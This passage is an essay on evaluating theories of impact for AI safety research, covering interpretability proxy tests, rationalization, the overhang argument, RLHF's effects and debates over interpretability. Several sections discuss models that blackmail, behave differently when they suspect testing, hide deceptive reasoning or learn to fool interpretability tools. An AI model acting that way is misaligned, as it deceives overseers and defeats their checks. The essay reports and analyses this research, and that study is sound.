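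### Tests that came late

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind lets researchers fit a proxy task to what they have already found, but the task must be an objective test that isn't phrased only in the terms of interpretability. This rule deals with much of the problem. For example, the team would give little weight to a claim that one part of an autoencoder seems to represent the model's awareness of being tested, and more weight to evidence that adjusting the model along the corresponding direction changed how often it resorted to blackmail. The team also limits the search by letting a researcher who ends her exploration period without a task extend it only once.

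It gives short histories of three projects that it supervised. Two of them found their tests late.

Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando were using sparse autoencoders to study hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements by a language model, when they stumbled on features that seemed to be active only when a model knew facts about the person or thing in a sentence, and others that were active only when it didn't. To identify these features more precisely, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024, *Do I Know This Entity?*) asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got everything wrong. Then they looked for the features that best separated known from unknown names across all four categories. The feature they chose for known names was active for "Michael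 Jordan", and the one for unknown names was active for the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

The test used 100 questions about unknown names, put to the chat version of the model. Turning up the part for unknown names made the smaller Gemma model decline to answer almost every time. Removing that part's direction from the model made it decline much less often. Turning up the part for known names made it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in one of Meta's Llama models.

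Google DeepMind's team points out that there are many ways to stop a model from saying "I don't know", so finding one would normally prove little. The team counts this test as evidence because Obeso and Ferrando found the relevant parts of the model with a search that didn't involve declining to answer. They chose the test last, but its result was still a prediction in the philosophers' sense, because they hadn't used that behaviour to build their theory.

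The other late test was the hybrid that Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin built, in which a reasoning model steers a base model towards steps such as checking a result or doubling back. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* that the hybrid closed up to 91 percent of the accuracy gap between the two models. In the best case, the base model solved 63.4 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems, the reasoning model 86.4 percent and the hybrid 84.4 percent.

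That was the best of ten comparisons. The median was about 57 percent, and one pair of models recovered 3.5 percent. The team's checks on the best pair also showed that much of the gain had little to do with timing. A single general nudge towards the reasoning model's style brought the base model to 76.8 percent, and nudging it towards random kinds of step brought it to 77.8. Choosing the right step at the right time therefore added about 7 of the 21 points. On the competition problems, the two smallest base models gained only about 2 points each, and Venhoff and colleagues suggest that the nudges may be less precise in small models. These results count against the strongest form of the theory, that timing is all a base model lacks. They also suggest that the test was a good one, since the researchers chose it to fit their idea and it could still produce a result they wouldn't have chosen.

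The third project, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang's attempt to stop a model from learning a misleading cue, had its goal and its test from the start. The method that finally worked finds the directions in the model's activations that correspond to unwanted concepts and removes (or "ablates") them during training. Having the test first helped them see that earlier methods had failed. But they also tried several candidate datasets for the test. If a team kept whichever dataset its method did well on, an early test would protect it no better than a late one. Nothing in Google DeepMind's account suggests that this happened here, but having the test early doesn't rule it out.

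An early test can even do harm. Jack Lindsey, who leads an interpretability team at Anthropic, told the Google DeepMind team that he finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not particularly helpful along the way. His team's work on Sonnet 4.5 shows one reason. They wanted to know how often the model would misbehave if it didn't suspect it was being tested. If they had started by looking for the adjustment that produced the most misbehaviour, they would have found one, and the rate they measured would have been meaningless.

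All of these tests check only the result, which is the first step in a theory of impact. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that their finding could make training reasoning models more efficient, while Google DeepMind's team describes the aim as understanding what reasoning training teaches a model. The hybrid model's scores fit both purposes equally well, and faster training of more capable models is not obviously good for safety.

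The purpose of a finished project can also change. Ferrando and colleagues introduced their work as a step towards understanding hallucinations, which they said limit the use of language models in settings such as healthcare. A year later, the Google DeepMind team wrote that the project had mattered more as evidence that autoencoders are good for exploring a model. The team is open about judging this in hindsight, and it may well be right, but testing the claim would require knowing how many similar explorations found nothing.

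### What a suspicion justifies

People often respond to a late reason by attacking the motive behind it. This is easy, because almost everybody has a motive the critic can point to. A researcher may like her method, be paid to use it, or have built a reputation on it. The charge is also very hard to answer. Her sincere denial doesn't settle it, because someone who had rationalized would deny it just as sincerely. Her memory of why she chose the project is weak evidence, as the experiment with the switched photographs suggests, and few people keep notes that would settle the matter.

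A motive is poor evidence about a project for the same reason that a pathway found after a long search is. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that 95 percent of researchers with useless projects enjoy their methods, and so do 90 percent of researchers with useful ones. A critic who thinks one project in four is useful should lower his estimate only from 25 percent to 24 when he learns that a researcher enjoys her method, though he may feel that he has seen through her.

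He would learn more by checking the pathway more carefully. In the earlier example, a quick reading let through 20 percent of the pathways for useless projects. Suppose he now works through each step and calls the people who are supposed to use the result, and this lets through only 1 percent of the pathways for useless projects. He is also stricter with useful projects, and passes 50 percent of their pathways instead of 60. Even if the researcher can try 19 pathways, a useless project now has only a 17 percent chance of getting one past him (1 − 0.99¹⁹), while a useful project is still almost certain to. The likelihood ratio is about 5.8, nearly twice what he got from a quick reading of one pathway named in advance.

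Suppose a reviewer receives 100 projects, 25 of them useful, and every researcher found her reason after choosing her project. If he rejects them all on that basis, he loses the 25 useful ones. If he reads them quickly, he passes 99, which hardly sorts them. If he checks them carefully, he passes about 38, including the 25 useful ones.

A reviewer with a hundred applications and a weekend can't check every theory of impact. Signs of rationalization can help him decide which ones to check. If he has no time to check a suspicious one, he should treat it as if the applicant had left it blank and judge the project on whatever else he knows about it.

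## Claims of impact that no result could count against

Carefully checking a theory of impact helps a reviewer only if the check could turn up evidence against it. A pathway is unfalsifiable if no possible observation would show that it had failed.

The idea comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who wanted to distinguish scientific theories from other kinds. He noticed that followers of the psychologist Alfred Adler could explain anything people did. If one man pushed a child into the water to drown it and another gave his life to save it, an Adlerian could say that both felt inferior, and that the first needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Einstein, by contrast, had calculated how far starlight bends as it passes the sun, and photographs of a 1919 eclipse could have shown that he was wrong. Popper thought unfalsifiable claims could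 be meaningful and even true, but that nobody could test them.

### Three kinds of unfalsifiable pathway

Some pathways make no testable prediction, such as "Better understanding will help make advanced AI safe" or any claim that somebody will use a result one day. Popper pointed out that no search can refute a statement that something exists somewhere, because it may be in a place nobody has looked. Similarly, no number of years without a user can refute "a developer will eventually use our detector". The claim could be proved false if it included a deadline, such as the end of 2028.

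Other pathways depend on a comparison with an alternative that nobody can observe, as when a researcher says that things would have gone worse without her. Every claim of impact involves such a comparison, and in some fields people can test it. A charity can give bed nets to half the villages in a district and compare them with the other half. But the history of AI happens only once, so there is no comparison group.

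A researcher can also replace each pathway that fails with a new one, like the detector builder who changed "a developer" to "a regulator". No failure can then count against her belief that the project is worthwhile, because she can always add another pathway. If she had said at the start that there were only three, the failure of all three would have counted against it.

A claim that nobody can test yet may still be falsifiable. In 1705 the astronomer Edmond Halley predicted that a comet he had seen in 1682 would return in 1758. He died in 1742, before anyone could check, but because he had named a year, the comet's failure to appear would have refuted him. A theory of impact about AI systems of the 2030s can be falsifiable in the same way if its author says what she expects people to see. If the theory's pathway has several steps, she can usually test one or two of them now.

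### The overhang argument

Richard Ngo, a former researcher at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, thinks his field has relied heavily on claims that nobody could test. In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), he argues that researchers who said they were working on safety did much to speed up AI over the past decade. He partly blames reasoning about marginal impact, the difference one person's extra effort makes given what everyone else is doing. A researcher can imagine many ways the future could go, and many ways the past could have gone without her, so she can focus on the ones in which the work she already wanted to do turns out to help. Ngo compares her to an investor who thinks the market is a bubble but promises to sell just before it bursts.

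His main example is the overhang argument, which goes like this:

1. How capable AI systems are depends on several inputs, such as hardware, algorithms and money.
2. If people neglect one input while the others grow, they build up unused potential, called an overhang.
3. When somebody supplies the missing input, AI will improve in a sudden jump, and people will have little time to adapt.
4. So it is safer to work on the neglected input now, because later progress will then be slower.

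In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI, says he would much rather live in a world where it costs $10 billion to train an AI that transforms society than one where it costs $1 billion. He argues that companies would then have less room to increase their spending quickly. If, to use an invented figure, no company could ever raise more than $100 billion, companies could rapidly multiply their spending a hundredfold from $1 billion, but only tenfold from $10 billion.

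Ngo starts from a simpler model, in which things take time and people who do something earlier can do more later. The overhang argument works only if some other input is scarce enough to hold progress back after the speedup. He says people picked whichever input they wanted to speed up and assumed, often without saying so, that another would be scarce. Since different people defended speeding up algorithms, investment and public understanding, hardly any input was left to be the scarce one. He calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps".

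The best remaining candidate was hardware, which is slow to manufacture. But success in AI attracted money for hardware too. Ngo cites figures attributing 39 percent of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025 to AI investment. He concludes that the argument is in some sense unfalsifiable, because "we can always construct counterfactuals which are worse than our current situation."

Ngo also remembers Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would reduce a hardware overhang. When Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for chip factories, he concluded that the overhang had not been Altman's real reason. Altman publicly justified the plans by saying that the world needed more chip factories and data centres than anyone was planning to build. A person can believe both arguments, but it would be odd to want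 more chips while worrying that there will be too many.

### Testing the argument in parts

Ngo says both that the overhang argument is unfalsifiable and that events have gone against it. Strictly, these can't both be true of the same claim, but they can be true of different parts of the argument, as one commenter's defense of it made clear. The commenter argued that speeding up AI brings powerful systems sooner, but that progress at any given level of ability is then slower because less hardware exists at that earlier date. On this view, the extra months matter most when systems are close to dangerous, because research and regulation are easier then. Several of these claims could turn out to be false.

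| Part of the argument | What would count against it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The hardware supply grows at its own pace, however useful AI becomes. | Investment in hardware jumps when AI gets better. | Investment jumped. Another defender replies that it would have jumped whenever the race began, and faster if later. |
| Hardware will limit progress when systems become dangerous. | AI systems improve their own software quickly on existing hardware. | Undecided. |
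| Time near the dangerous level is worth more than time before it. | Early safety research turns out to be as useful as late research. | Nobody has measured this. |
| The world would be worse off without the early push. | Nothing. | None possible. |

In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), Christiano writes that the evidence is very uncertain but suggests that AI research done by AI might overcome limits on computing power. That would seriously weaken the second part of the defense. Ngo goes further, arguing that people who take this possibility seriously can't consistently defend having used up the hardware overhang. The defender disagrees, because software would still improve more slowly with less hardware. Another commenter replies that the fastest software progress now looks likely to coincide with the fastest hardware growth, which would make the timing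 of the early push about as bad as possible.

One commenter who used to find the argument extremely convincing now sees recent events as evidence against it, and doubts that progress would have been much faster if the language model boom had come four years later. So at least one person held a version of the argument that evidence could weaken. Ngo worried that different people would defend different versions, so he asked for a written one to respond to. The defender knew of no great resource and suggested Christiano's posts. Even if every part of an argument is testable, it is hard to refute when nobody has set it out in full.

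### Training models from human feedback

Christiano made his overhang argument while defending his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the kind of answers people prefer when they compare its outputs. He worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, and OpenAI later used it in ChatGPT. He published his defence in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, but he had first written about the idea in 2015, so his main reason was not an afterthought.

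His reason was that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to have people judge its actions and train it on their judgements. He expected this to run into serious problems, because people can't always tell whether an action will have bad consequences. But before 2017, most researchers he talked to weren't interested in those problems, because they thought human judgements were too expensive for the method to be practical. He wanted to get the basic version working so that researchers would move on to the deeper problems. He also thought they would learn more about failures by building such systems than by arguing about them.

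Christiano answered the charge that he had made AI more profitable, and so hastened dangerous systems, by arguing that RLHF mattered little to revenue at the time. He said that training on examples of good answers worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed RLHF anyway. In a footnote added later, he makes a wild guess that his work at OpenAI sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI a few days closer.

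Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, commented first. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and led to something like $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He also said that people who defended RLHF in earlier arguments had told him it might well not happen without them, rather than relying on the claim that others would do it anyway.

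Habryka's last point suggests a test that works even when nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise: assume the same alternative for benefits and harms. Suppose a project does 10 units of good for safety and 8 units of harm by speeding up AI, and there is a three in four chance that others would have done it anyway. The researcher is then responsible for a quarter of each, 2.5 units of good and 2 of harm, which leaves 0.5. If she discounts only the harm, she gets 10 − 2 = 8. A commenter on Ngo's post called this "accounting fraud". Another replied that counterfactual accounting applies to benefits and harms alike. That is true, so a critic shouldn't discount only the benefits either.

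Christiano replied to Habryka that human feedback had made only a modest difference over training on good examples. He thought ChatGPT took off because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use, at a time when people hadn't noticed how good language models had become, and that they would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He also observed that if every important event in AI gets this much credit for investment, the total comes to far more than the investment that actually occurred.

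Part of this dispute could be tested by training one chatbot with human feedback and another only on good examples, then seeing which one people prefer. Ngo thinks such evidence already existed. OpenAI had reported that its raters preferred a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion weights to a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Ngo adds that the larger model had already been trained on examples. That detail isn't in OpenAI's sentence, and the relevance of the comparison depends on it. When a commenter asked whether the small model had merely learned to please those raters, Ngo conceded that this could shrink the gap a lot. He still finds it suspect that Christiano didn't mention the result. Whether a boom like ChatGPT's would have come soon anyway is much harder to test.

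Evidence could count against Christiano's original reason for working on RLHF. He wrote that if this whole approach to alignment couldn't work, that would be a powerful argument against having worked on RLHF. In another reply to Habryka, he said the most compelling argument against his work's impact was that most of the follow-up research didn't work well with GPT-3. If the next step had to wait for better models, the work on RLHF could perhaps have waited too. Ngo says that, to a first approximation, the next step never happened.

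Sam Marks, who leads an Anthropic team working on that next step, disagrees about the value of the first step. He says researchers need the simple method as a baseline to tell whether a more complicated one adds anything. He finds most of Christiano's case solid in retrospect, but calls the overhang argument "bad or half-baked".

### Could anything count against Ngo's view?

Marks told Ngo that he would change his own work if research like Christiano's had made things worse, and asked for a careful account of the benefits as well as the harms. He listed ways in which things are better than they could be. For example, today's systems could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, and people can read much of their reasoning in ordinary language. Ngo replied that he doesn't think anyone can reliably evaluate such counterfactuals. He agreed that many things had gone better than expected but thought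 this was mostly luck.

This reply has the same weakness as the overhang argument. If bad outcomes count against the researchers and good ones count as luck, no outcome can count in their favour. But Ngo's main charge is that people rationalized, and he did respond to evidence on that. He learned that Eliezer Yudkowsky, usually a severe critic of this kind of work, had praised a follow-up paper on human feedback for measuring how the method breaks down under pressure. Ngo said this moved him a little towards seeing the work as a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight.

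He proposes that people treat appeals to hard-to-evaluate counterfactuals as rationalization by default, unless the person making them has shown a lot of integrity. One commenter objected that such strict norms would rule out too many good plans, and wanted people to reason about alternatives as honestly as they can instead. Another thought that researchers who disagree about the facts can reach different conclusions without any of them being biased. Both objections have force, because a person may sincerely hold an untestable belief and act on it. That belief deserves little weight from others, but it isn't a rationalization if she would change course if she stopped believing it.

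Ngo would rather people did open-ended science. He considers research robustly valuable if it aims at deep understanding and the people doing it have high integrity, and he often pictures Darwin staring at birds and beetles that others found mundane. Supporting examples are easy to find in retrospect, because people remember the curious scientists who discovered something and forget the rest. Ngo also says that a field often takes decades to recognise a breakthrough. If so, ten years without a recognised result wouldn't count against a project. Marks thinks Ngo overestimates his own ability to recognise real progress, and prefers to judge an insight by whether it has a practical use.

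Individual scientific claims are easier to test than theories of impact. Ngo praises work on double descent, a puzzling effect in which a model's errors fall, rise and then fall again as the model grows. An explanation of double descent makes predictions about models that nobody has trained yet, so experiments could soon show it to be wrong. But the claim that explaining double descent will make the world safer is as hard to test as any other theory of impact. Ngo partly avoids this problem because he doesn't rest his case on predicted consequences, though "robustly valuable" is still a claim about consequences.

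### Stating the deciding beliefs in advance

Ngo proposes that people state the cruxes of their decisions, meaning the beliefs that would change the decision if they proved false. If a crux is disproved, others should expect them either to acknowledge it or to say publicly that they now rely on a different one. He wants individuals to do this in their own names, because nobody in particular has to answer for a group's statement. His example is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. If Amodei had publicly discussed an intention not to push AI capabilities forward, Ngo argues, employees and outsiders could have responded when Anthropic began pushing them forward. Amodei has said in an interview that Anthropic held back a usable chatbot before ChatGPT's release for fear of speeding up the race, and Ngo credits the company for that.

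Researchers may change a crux, but they must do so publicly, which makes the remedy useful against pathways that replace one another. If a researcher switches from a pathway through developers to one through regulators, everyone can see the change and count how often she makes one.

Ngo wrote in his post that Amodei was unwilling to hold back even a paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more data and computing power. Commenters produced evidence that the paper had been withheld for about six months, and a source had told one of them that Amodei opposed publishing it. Because Ngo had made a specific claim about a specific paper, this evidence could count against it, and he retracted the claim in the text.

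In the same discussion, a former member of OpenAI's reinforcement learning team describes having studied what happens when a model is trained too hard on an imperfect measure of success. This commenter no longer endorses the theory that the work would help with alignment. Marks says that his main aim isn't to put Anthropic ahead, and proposes checking this by asking whether he would be glad for every developer to have his research. He admits that he has published less recently, which he calls "maybe a bad sign", and gives some other reasons for it.

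The remedy can fail because people can choose cruxes that will never be tested, or defend a belief more stubbornly because they announced it, as the model of sunk costs by Eyster and colleagues predicts. Marks's plan for safe development shows how hard it is to choose a good crux. He wants each generation of AI to help make the next one safe without taking over. Ngo objects that nobody can see how close a takeover is, so a company could believe that the plan was working until the day it failed. Ngo suggests watching whether AI systems gain more power on their own behalf than people gain by using them. People could see a failure of that kind early, though Ngo admits that it is difficult to say what counts as control.

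### The sample statement, with a way to fail

The researcher with the autoencoder can apply this to her own sentence about better understanding. A version that could fail would be:

"By June, a detector built on our autoencoder will catch at least 80 percent of a model's lies on subjects we did not use to build it, while flagging at most 1 percent of the model's honest answers. It will also catch more lies than a second model that only reads the answers, at the same rate of false alarms. If it fails either test, we will stop building detectors from autoencoders."

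Because there is a date, she can't say that the detector will work eventually. The second model gives her a comparison she can observe, instead of an imagined world without her project. Under the last sentence, she may still find another use for the autoencoder, but she will have to say that the detector failed.

To run the test, she needs answers she knows are lies, which she could get by instructing the model to lie. She then has to assume that these lies look the same inside the model as lies it tells unprompted, and she should write down this separate assumption too. Even if the detector passes, it may not work on a more capable model, but she can test that when the next model comes out.

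She also has to choose the 80 percent threshold honestly. If early experiments have already shown her that the detector catches 95 percent, she is risking nothing. She can ask a colleague who doubts that autoencoders are useful to write down his guess before the test. If he also expects the detector to pass, she should choose a harder test.

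## Impact through better understanding: the case of interpretability

The lie detector statement is falsifiable, but it replaces the researcher's original goal of understanding what goes on inside the model with the goal of building a detector. Many interpretability researchers would say she has given up the more valuable half of her project, because people often find the best uses of a discovery after they have made it.

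To get from understanding to impact, she needs five premises:

1. Understanding how AI systems work helps people make them safe.
2. This project adds to that understanding.
3. It adds the kind of understanding that safety needs.
4. The understanding arrives in time and reaches someone who can use it.
5. Even counting its harms, the project does more good than the alternatives.

Her original sentence, "Better understanding of model internals will help make advanced AI safe", contains only the first of the five premises. Few people dispute that premise, so a researcher who defends it can feel that she has defended her project when she still has to defend the other four.

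### Testing the premises

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, explains why understanding models should help with safety. Programmers often look for a bug by making the program print messages as it runs, which gives them a little information at a time, some of it misleading. When they switch to a debugger, a tool for inspecting the program directly, they often find that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao expects understanding a model's internals to correct assumptions in the same way, especially when the model's behaviour fits two explanations equally well, such as that it is honest and that it is scheming. He also thinks a safety method is more likely to keep working on future systems, or at least to give some warning before it fails, if people know why it works.

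This is convincing as long as the people who understand the system also want it to be safe and can act on what they know. Segerie points out that atomic bombs are still dangerous even though people know exactly how they work.

Researchers find it harder to judge whether their own project adds understanding. Segerie mocks his younger self for spending five hours on the mathematics of induction heads and coming away sure that he understood much more. Gao suggests tests that don't depend on how the researcher feels. One is to write an explanation of what makes a part of the model active, replace that part's real activity with what the explanation predicts, and see whether the model still performs as well. Another is to switch off everything except the circuit, the components that researchers believe produce a behaviour, and see whether the behaviour remains.

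Gao admits that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests he and his colleagues can think of, so researchers use weaker ones, on which the field has improved. A well-known circuit from 2022 used more than two dozen of a model's attention heads, each with 64 channels, or over 1,500 channels for one simple behaviour. Gao's team now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the team trained new models to be easier to interpret, while the 2022 researchers explained an existing one. Gao thinks this makes the comparison harder but still meaningful.

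A project can add real understanding that is irrelevant to safety. In a comment on Segerie's essay, one reader accused people who say "understanding networks makes them safe" of equivocating, since some of what happens inside a network matters for safety and far more of it doesn't. The commenter compared them to someone who wants to mass-produce a superconductor and starts by trying to find out how superconductors work. The search for a theory may fail, and even if it succeeds, designing a cheap material would still be a separate, difficult problem. Other people might find one sooner by testing materials. Similarly, a perfect account of how a model represents French verbs would be new knowledge, but it wouldn't help anyone decide whether to trust the model.

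Segerie makes a related point about discoveries that look dangerous. If part of a model is active for pictures of guns, the model may be dangerous or just good at recognising dangerous guns, and we can't tell which from that part alone.

Understanding also has to come soon enough. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, argues that people can't stop AI progress but can steer it. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, report that he hopes for something like an MRI scan for AI in five to ten years, which means between 2030 and 2035, since he was writing in April 2025. If dangerous systems arrive before then, his timetable is too slow.

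The size of the explanation is another obstacle. A commenter on Segerie's essay estimated that a full explanation of a model with a trillion weights would take at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages, even if it were a thousand times shorter than the model. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a reply to Segerie, suggests that nobody may need to read it all. Deception is a high-level behaviour, and perhaps only a few such behaviours are active each time a model produces a word, so checking those few could take little work. The reply presents this as plausible but doesn't claim that it is more likely than not.

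When researchers compare interpretability with alternatives, they disagree even about what counts as a benefit. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, lists better model designs that came out of the discovery of induction heads as one of the field's successes. Segerie lists such designs as a harm, because they make AI more capable. A researcher who justifies her project by its commercial or scientific value can side with Potts, but one who justifies it by safety needs a further argument to count faster progress in AI as a benefit. Several such arguments proved weak in the previous section.

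*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* concedes that none of its stories show that interpretability matters more than politics, coordination between developers or testing models from outside. It argues only that the world needs some fundamental interpretability research. That is a fair defence of the field, but it doesn't settle whether the researcher should do this work herself or whether the field already has enough people.

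### Nanda's nineteen theories

*A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda published in 2022 while working at Anthropic, includes many of the possible links between understanding and safety. Nanda was already an interpretability researcher and wanted to think more clearly about how his field might reduce the risk of catastrophe, so he spent one to three hours collecting 19 arguments he had heard. He described the ideas as scattered and early, and said that some overlapped.

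Some entries describe a specific use, such as checking a finished model for deception before release. One includes the question "do we even need a theory of impact?", followed by a question about in what world it would be unhelpful to understand how black-box systems work. This entry relies only on the premise that understanding helps and leaves out the other four premises.

Nanda suggested that readers rate each theory out of ten, and published the results from a small discussion group that had done so. The group gave its highest rating to the theory that interpretability would speed up other alignment research. Auditing models for deception came second, and auditing them for problems in general came third, though people disagreed about the third more than about the others near the top. The entry that questioned the need for a theory came fifteenth. The bottom two were helping regulators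 write better rules and helping rival developers trust each other.

Nanda warned readers not to take these quick ratings seriously. Still, the group rated a theory that depends on other alignment researchers highest, and theories that depend on governments and competitors lowest. The members may have been right that regulators and competitors are harder to influence. They may also have found it easier to imagine people like themselves using their work.

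The group's discussion was more useful than its scores because it revealed a disagreement about what to build. Nanda wanted to use interpretability tools on a model after training. He doubted that developers could use them during training, because this would push the model to find ways around them. A finished model would have had no feedback on how its thoughts look from the inside. He compared it to a person trying to hide his thoughts from mind-reading aliens without knowing what they can see.

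Others thought a clever model might learn not to think openly about deceiving anyone. They preferred to use the tools during training, because a model would have to deceive clumsily before it could deceive well, and the tools could steer it away from deception while it was still clumsy. Someone who changed sides in this argument would have to change projects, so the theories had some influence on which research these people did.

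In a December 2023 review of his post, Nanda said he was very satisfied with what it had achieved for the time it took. He said he goes back and forth on whether to think about theories of impact day to day or just try to do good science and pick the easy, useful projects. Either way, he would rather have several theories in mind than reason back carefully from one "specific and fragile theory of change".

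Having several theories is safer only if they can fail separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the 19 has a 5 percent chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 62 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁹). Suppose instead that all 19 need today's methods to work on much more advanced models, that this has a 25 percent chance, and that each theory then has an independent 20 percent chance. Each still has a 5 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is now just under 25 percent, and adding more theories can't raise it above 25 percent. The shared assumption may also be harder for a researcher to notice among 19 theories than if she relied on a single fragile one.

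### Choosing a reason from a menu

Nanda's list inspired the exercise described in *Impact stories for model internals*, held at a workshop for AI researchers in the summer of 2023. Participants looked at ready-made impact stories and said which excited them most. They then discussed why they liked a couple of these, what success would look like and how each story might fail.

People were most enthusiastic about five stories:

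- auditing a model for hidden problems
- unlearning, which means removing knowledge or a behaviour from a model
- eliciting latent knowledge, or getting at things a model knows but doesn't report
- mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags an answer when the model reached it by an unusual internal route
- general scientific understanding

The organiser had expected more scepticism about latent knowledge and anomaly detection, and thought the two might appeal aesthetically to a more academic audience. If so, taste influenced which theory people chose as well as which project.

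The participants had chosen to attend a session on model internals, so many of them probably liked the subject before they saw the stories. Their theories were post hoc but could still be honest, because people often recognise their own reason when somebody else puts it into words. A list of stories can also offer them a good reason they had missed.

The usual test is hard to apply to a participant, because if her chosen story turned out to be false she could move to the next one on the menu. It is better to ask what she would do differently for each story. The organiser gives an example of how much this can matter. If a researcher finds a dangerous ability in a model, the discovery is useful however crude her method was. If she finds none, she has learned very little unless her search was extremely thorough. So a participant who picks "auditing" to certify models as safe needs far more complete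 methods than one who picks it to catch a few bad ones. If she then runs the experiments she had already planned, without checking whether they suit either purpose, picking "auditing" has only changed how she describes her work.

### Segerie's objections and the replies

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie critiques Nanda's list. His most common objection is that people could do the same job better without interpretability.

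Segerie spends the most time on deception, which he takes to be the field's main motivation. He cites the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who had described eight levels of interpretability, of which only the top two offer some means of fighting deception. Segerie thought the field had reached the second level. He also quotes Hubinger's warning that there may be nothing to find, because a model that behaves well when it thinks someone is watching may have no plan yet for what to do when nobody is, just as a factory robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle. Segerie would rather have models reason step by step in ordinary English, so that people can follow their thinking.

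Hubinger replied that Segerie had left out half of his opinion, which is that the other methods are even harder. A model can be deceptive without writing its deception down in a form people can read. If developers train it not to write deceptive thoughts, it may get better at hiding them.

Segerie's objections to some of the other theories are shorter:

| Theory | Segerie's objection | A possible answer |
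|---|---|---|
| Interpretability helps people predict future systems. | People found that models suddenly learn to copy patterns by measuring their performance. Interpretability explained it afterwards. | An explanation could still predict something about models nobody has trained, but Segerie asked for a case where interpretability came first. |
| Regulators and companies can require it. | They can already require tests of behaviour. A paper with 50 proposals for AI companies doesn't mention interpretability. | Hubinger thinks good safety tests will probably need interpretability. |
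| It helps rival developers trust each other. | Public statements and work with governments do this more directly. | A statement can't show one developer what another's model would do. |
| Developers can use it during training. | The model may learn to fool the tool. | The tool might steer the model away before it can deceive well. |
| Nobody needs a theory of impact for understanding. | Money and researchers are limited. | None, if someone has to choose between two helpful projects. |

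Ngo, the critic of the overhang argument, thought Segerie was reasoning about research in the wrong way. He argued that nobody could have described the useful applications of electricity before anyone knew what it was, so failing to see how a new science would help is weak evidence against it. He thought interpretability was the best available route to a principled understanding of how AI systems learn, and that this was enough to recommend it. But he accepted, based on Segerie's figures on beginners' projects, that people were probably doing too much interpretability research.

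Segerie answered that this proves too much, since anyone could defend any research in the same way. Ngo then said he looks for deep problems with fascinating phenomena, especially where experiments give rapid feedback. These rule out some research, but they are criteria for good science, and a researcher could meet all of them while studying how metals crack.

Another commenter asked why researchers who want a principled understanding of learning don't work directly on mathematical theories of it and use interpretability to find where those theories fail. Ngo replied that such theories had not connected neural networks to the real world. The dispute is about how to pursue understanding, so even someone whose only goal is understanding still has to compare projects.

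Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, defended the work differently. He sees it mainly as a bet on new "affordances", things people will be able to do with a model that they can't do now. For example, researchers might automatically check claims about what a model is thinking about when it answers a question. Two AI systems in a debate could then challenge each other's internal reasoning as well as stated arguments. Shah said it was unclear how much this would add to ordinary cross-examination.

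He doesn't choose today's projects by working back too strictly from such uses, because he thinks nobody can predict what several more years of work will make possible. But his theory does affect his choices. He had become less excited about working out by hand how a model carries out a small algorithm, because such projects reuse well-tested techniques. He also liked to apply interpretability to practical tasks, since a researcher who has misunderstood the model will fail at them.

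Nanda said he largely agreed with both Ngo and Shah, though the two were defending different things. Ngo wanted a principled understanding of learning for its own sake as well as for safety. Shah said that if this were his goal, he would not be doing basic research on interpretability. A researcher who cites both should say which one she agrees with, because some projects make sense for one's reasons but not the other's.

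Shah also pointed out that two of Segerie's objections, that the work could help make AI more capable and that models could learn to fool the tools, apply to almost any method of training safe models. Segerie agreed that his criticism went beyond interpretability. He thought most alignment work was less important than governance work, and he had picked interpretability partly as a narrow subject to practise his writing on. He has since said that some of his claims are now incorrect and that the field looks more promising to him, mainly because of sparse autoencoders, though he stands by his view of the priorities.

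### The defence of curiosity

Ngo returned to the subject when Google DeepMind's team announced its more practical approach. He was the commenter who offered Newton and Darwin as examples of people who couldn't have given a theory of impact in advance. He thought they would have done even worse if they had considered only plans they expected to work within ten years. He thinks reasoning about impact steers people away from the open-ended curiosity that leads to the greatest discoveries.

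If he is right, asking for a theory of impact can lead a researcher who might have made a breakthrough to pick a smaller project because she can justify it. Nobody learns what she would have found, and a funder who only compares proposed projects won't notice the loss.

*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), a workshop response to Google DeepMind's document by David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, makes a similar case with a story about glass. Around 1600, the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, made spectacles, which were practical and changed people's lives. In 1609 Galileo ground Murano glass into lenses and improved a recent Dutch invention, the spyglass, from threefold magnification to twentyfold. The Venetian senators saw its military value, since it let them spot ships hours earlier, and doubled his salary. Then he pointed it at the sky, which had no military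 use, and saw moons going around Jupiter, which was evidence for Copernicus's theory that the Earth is a planet too.

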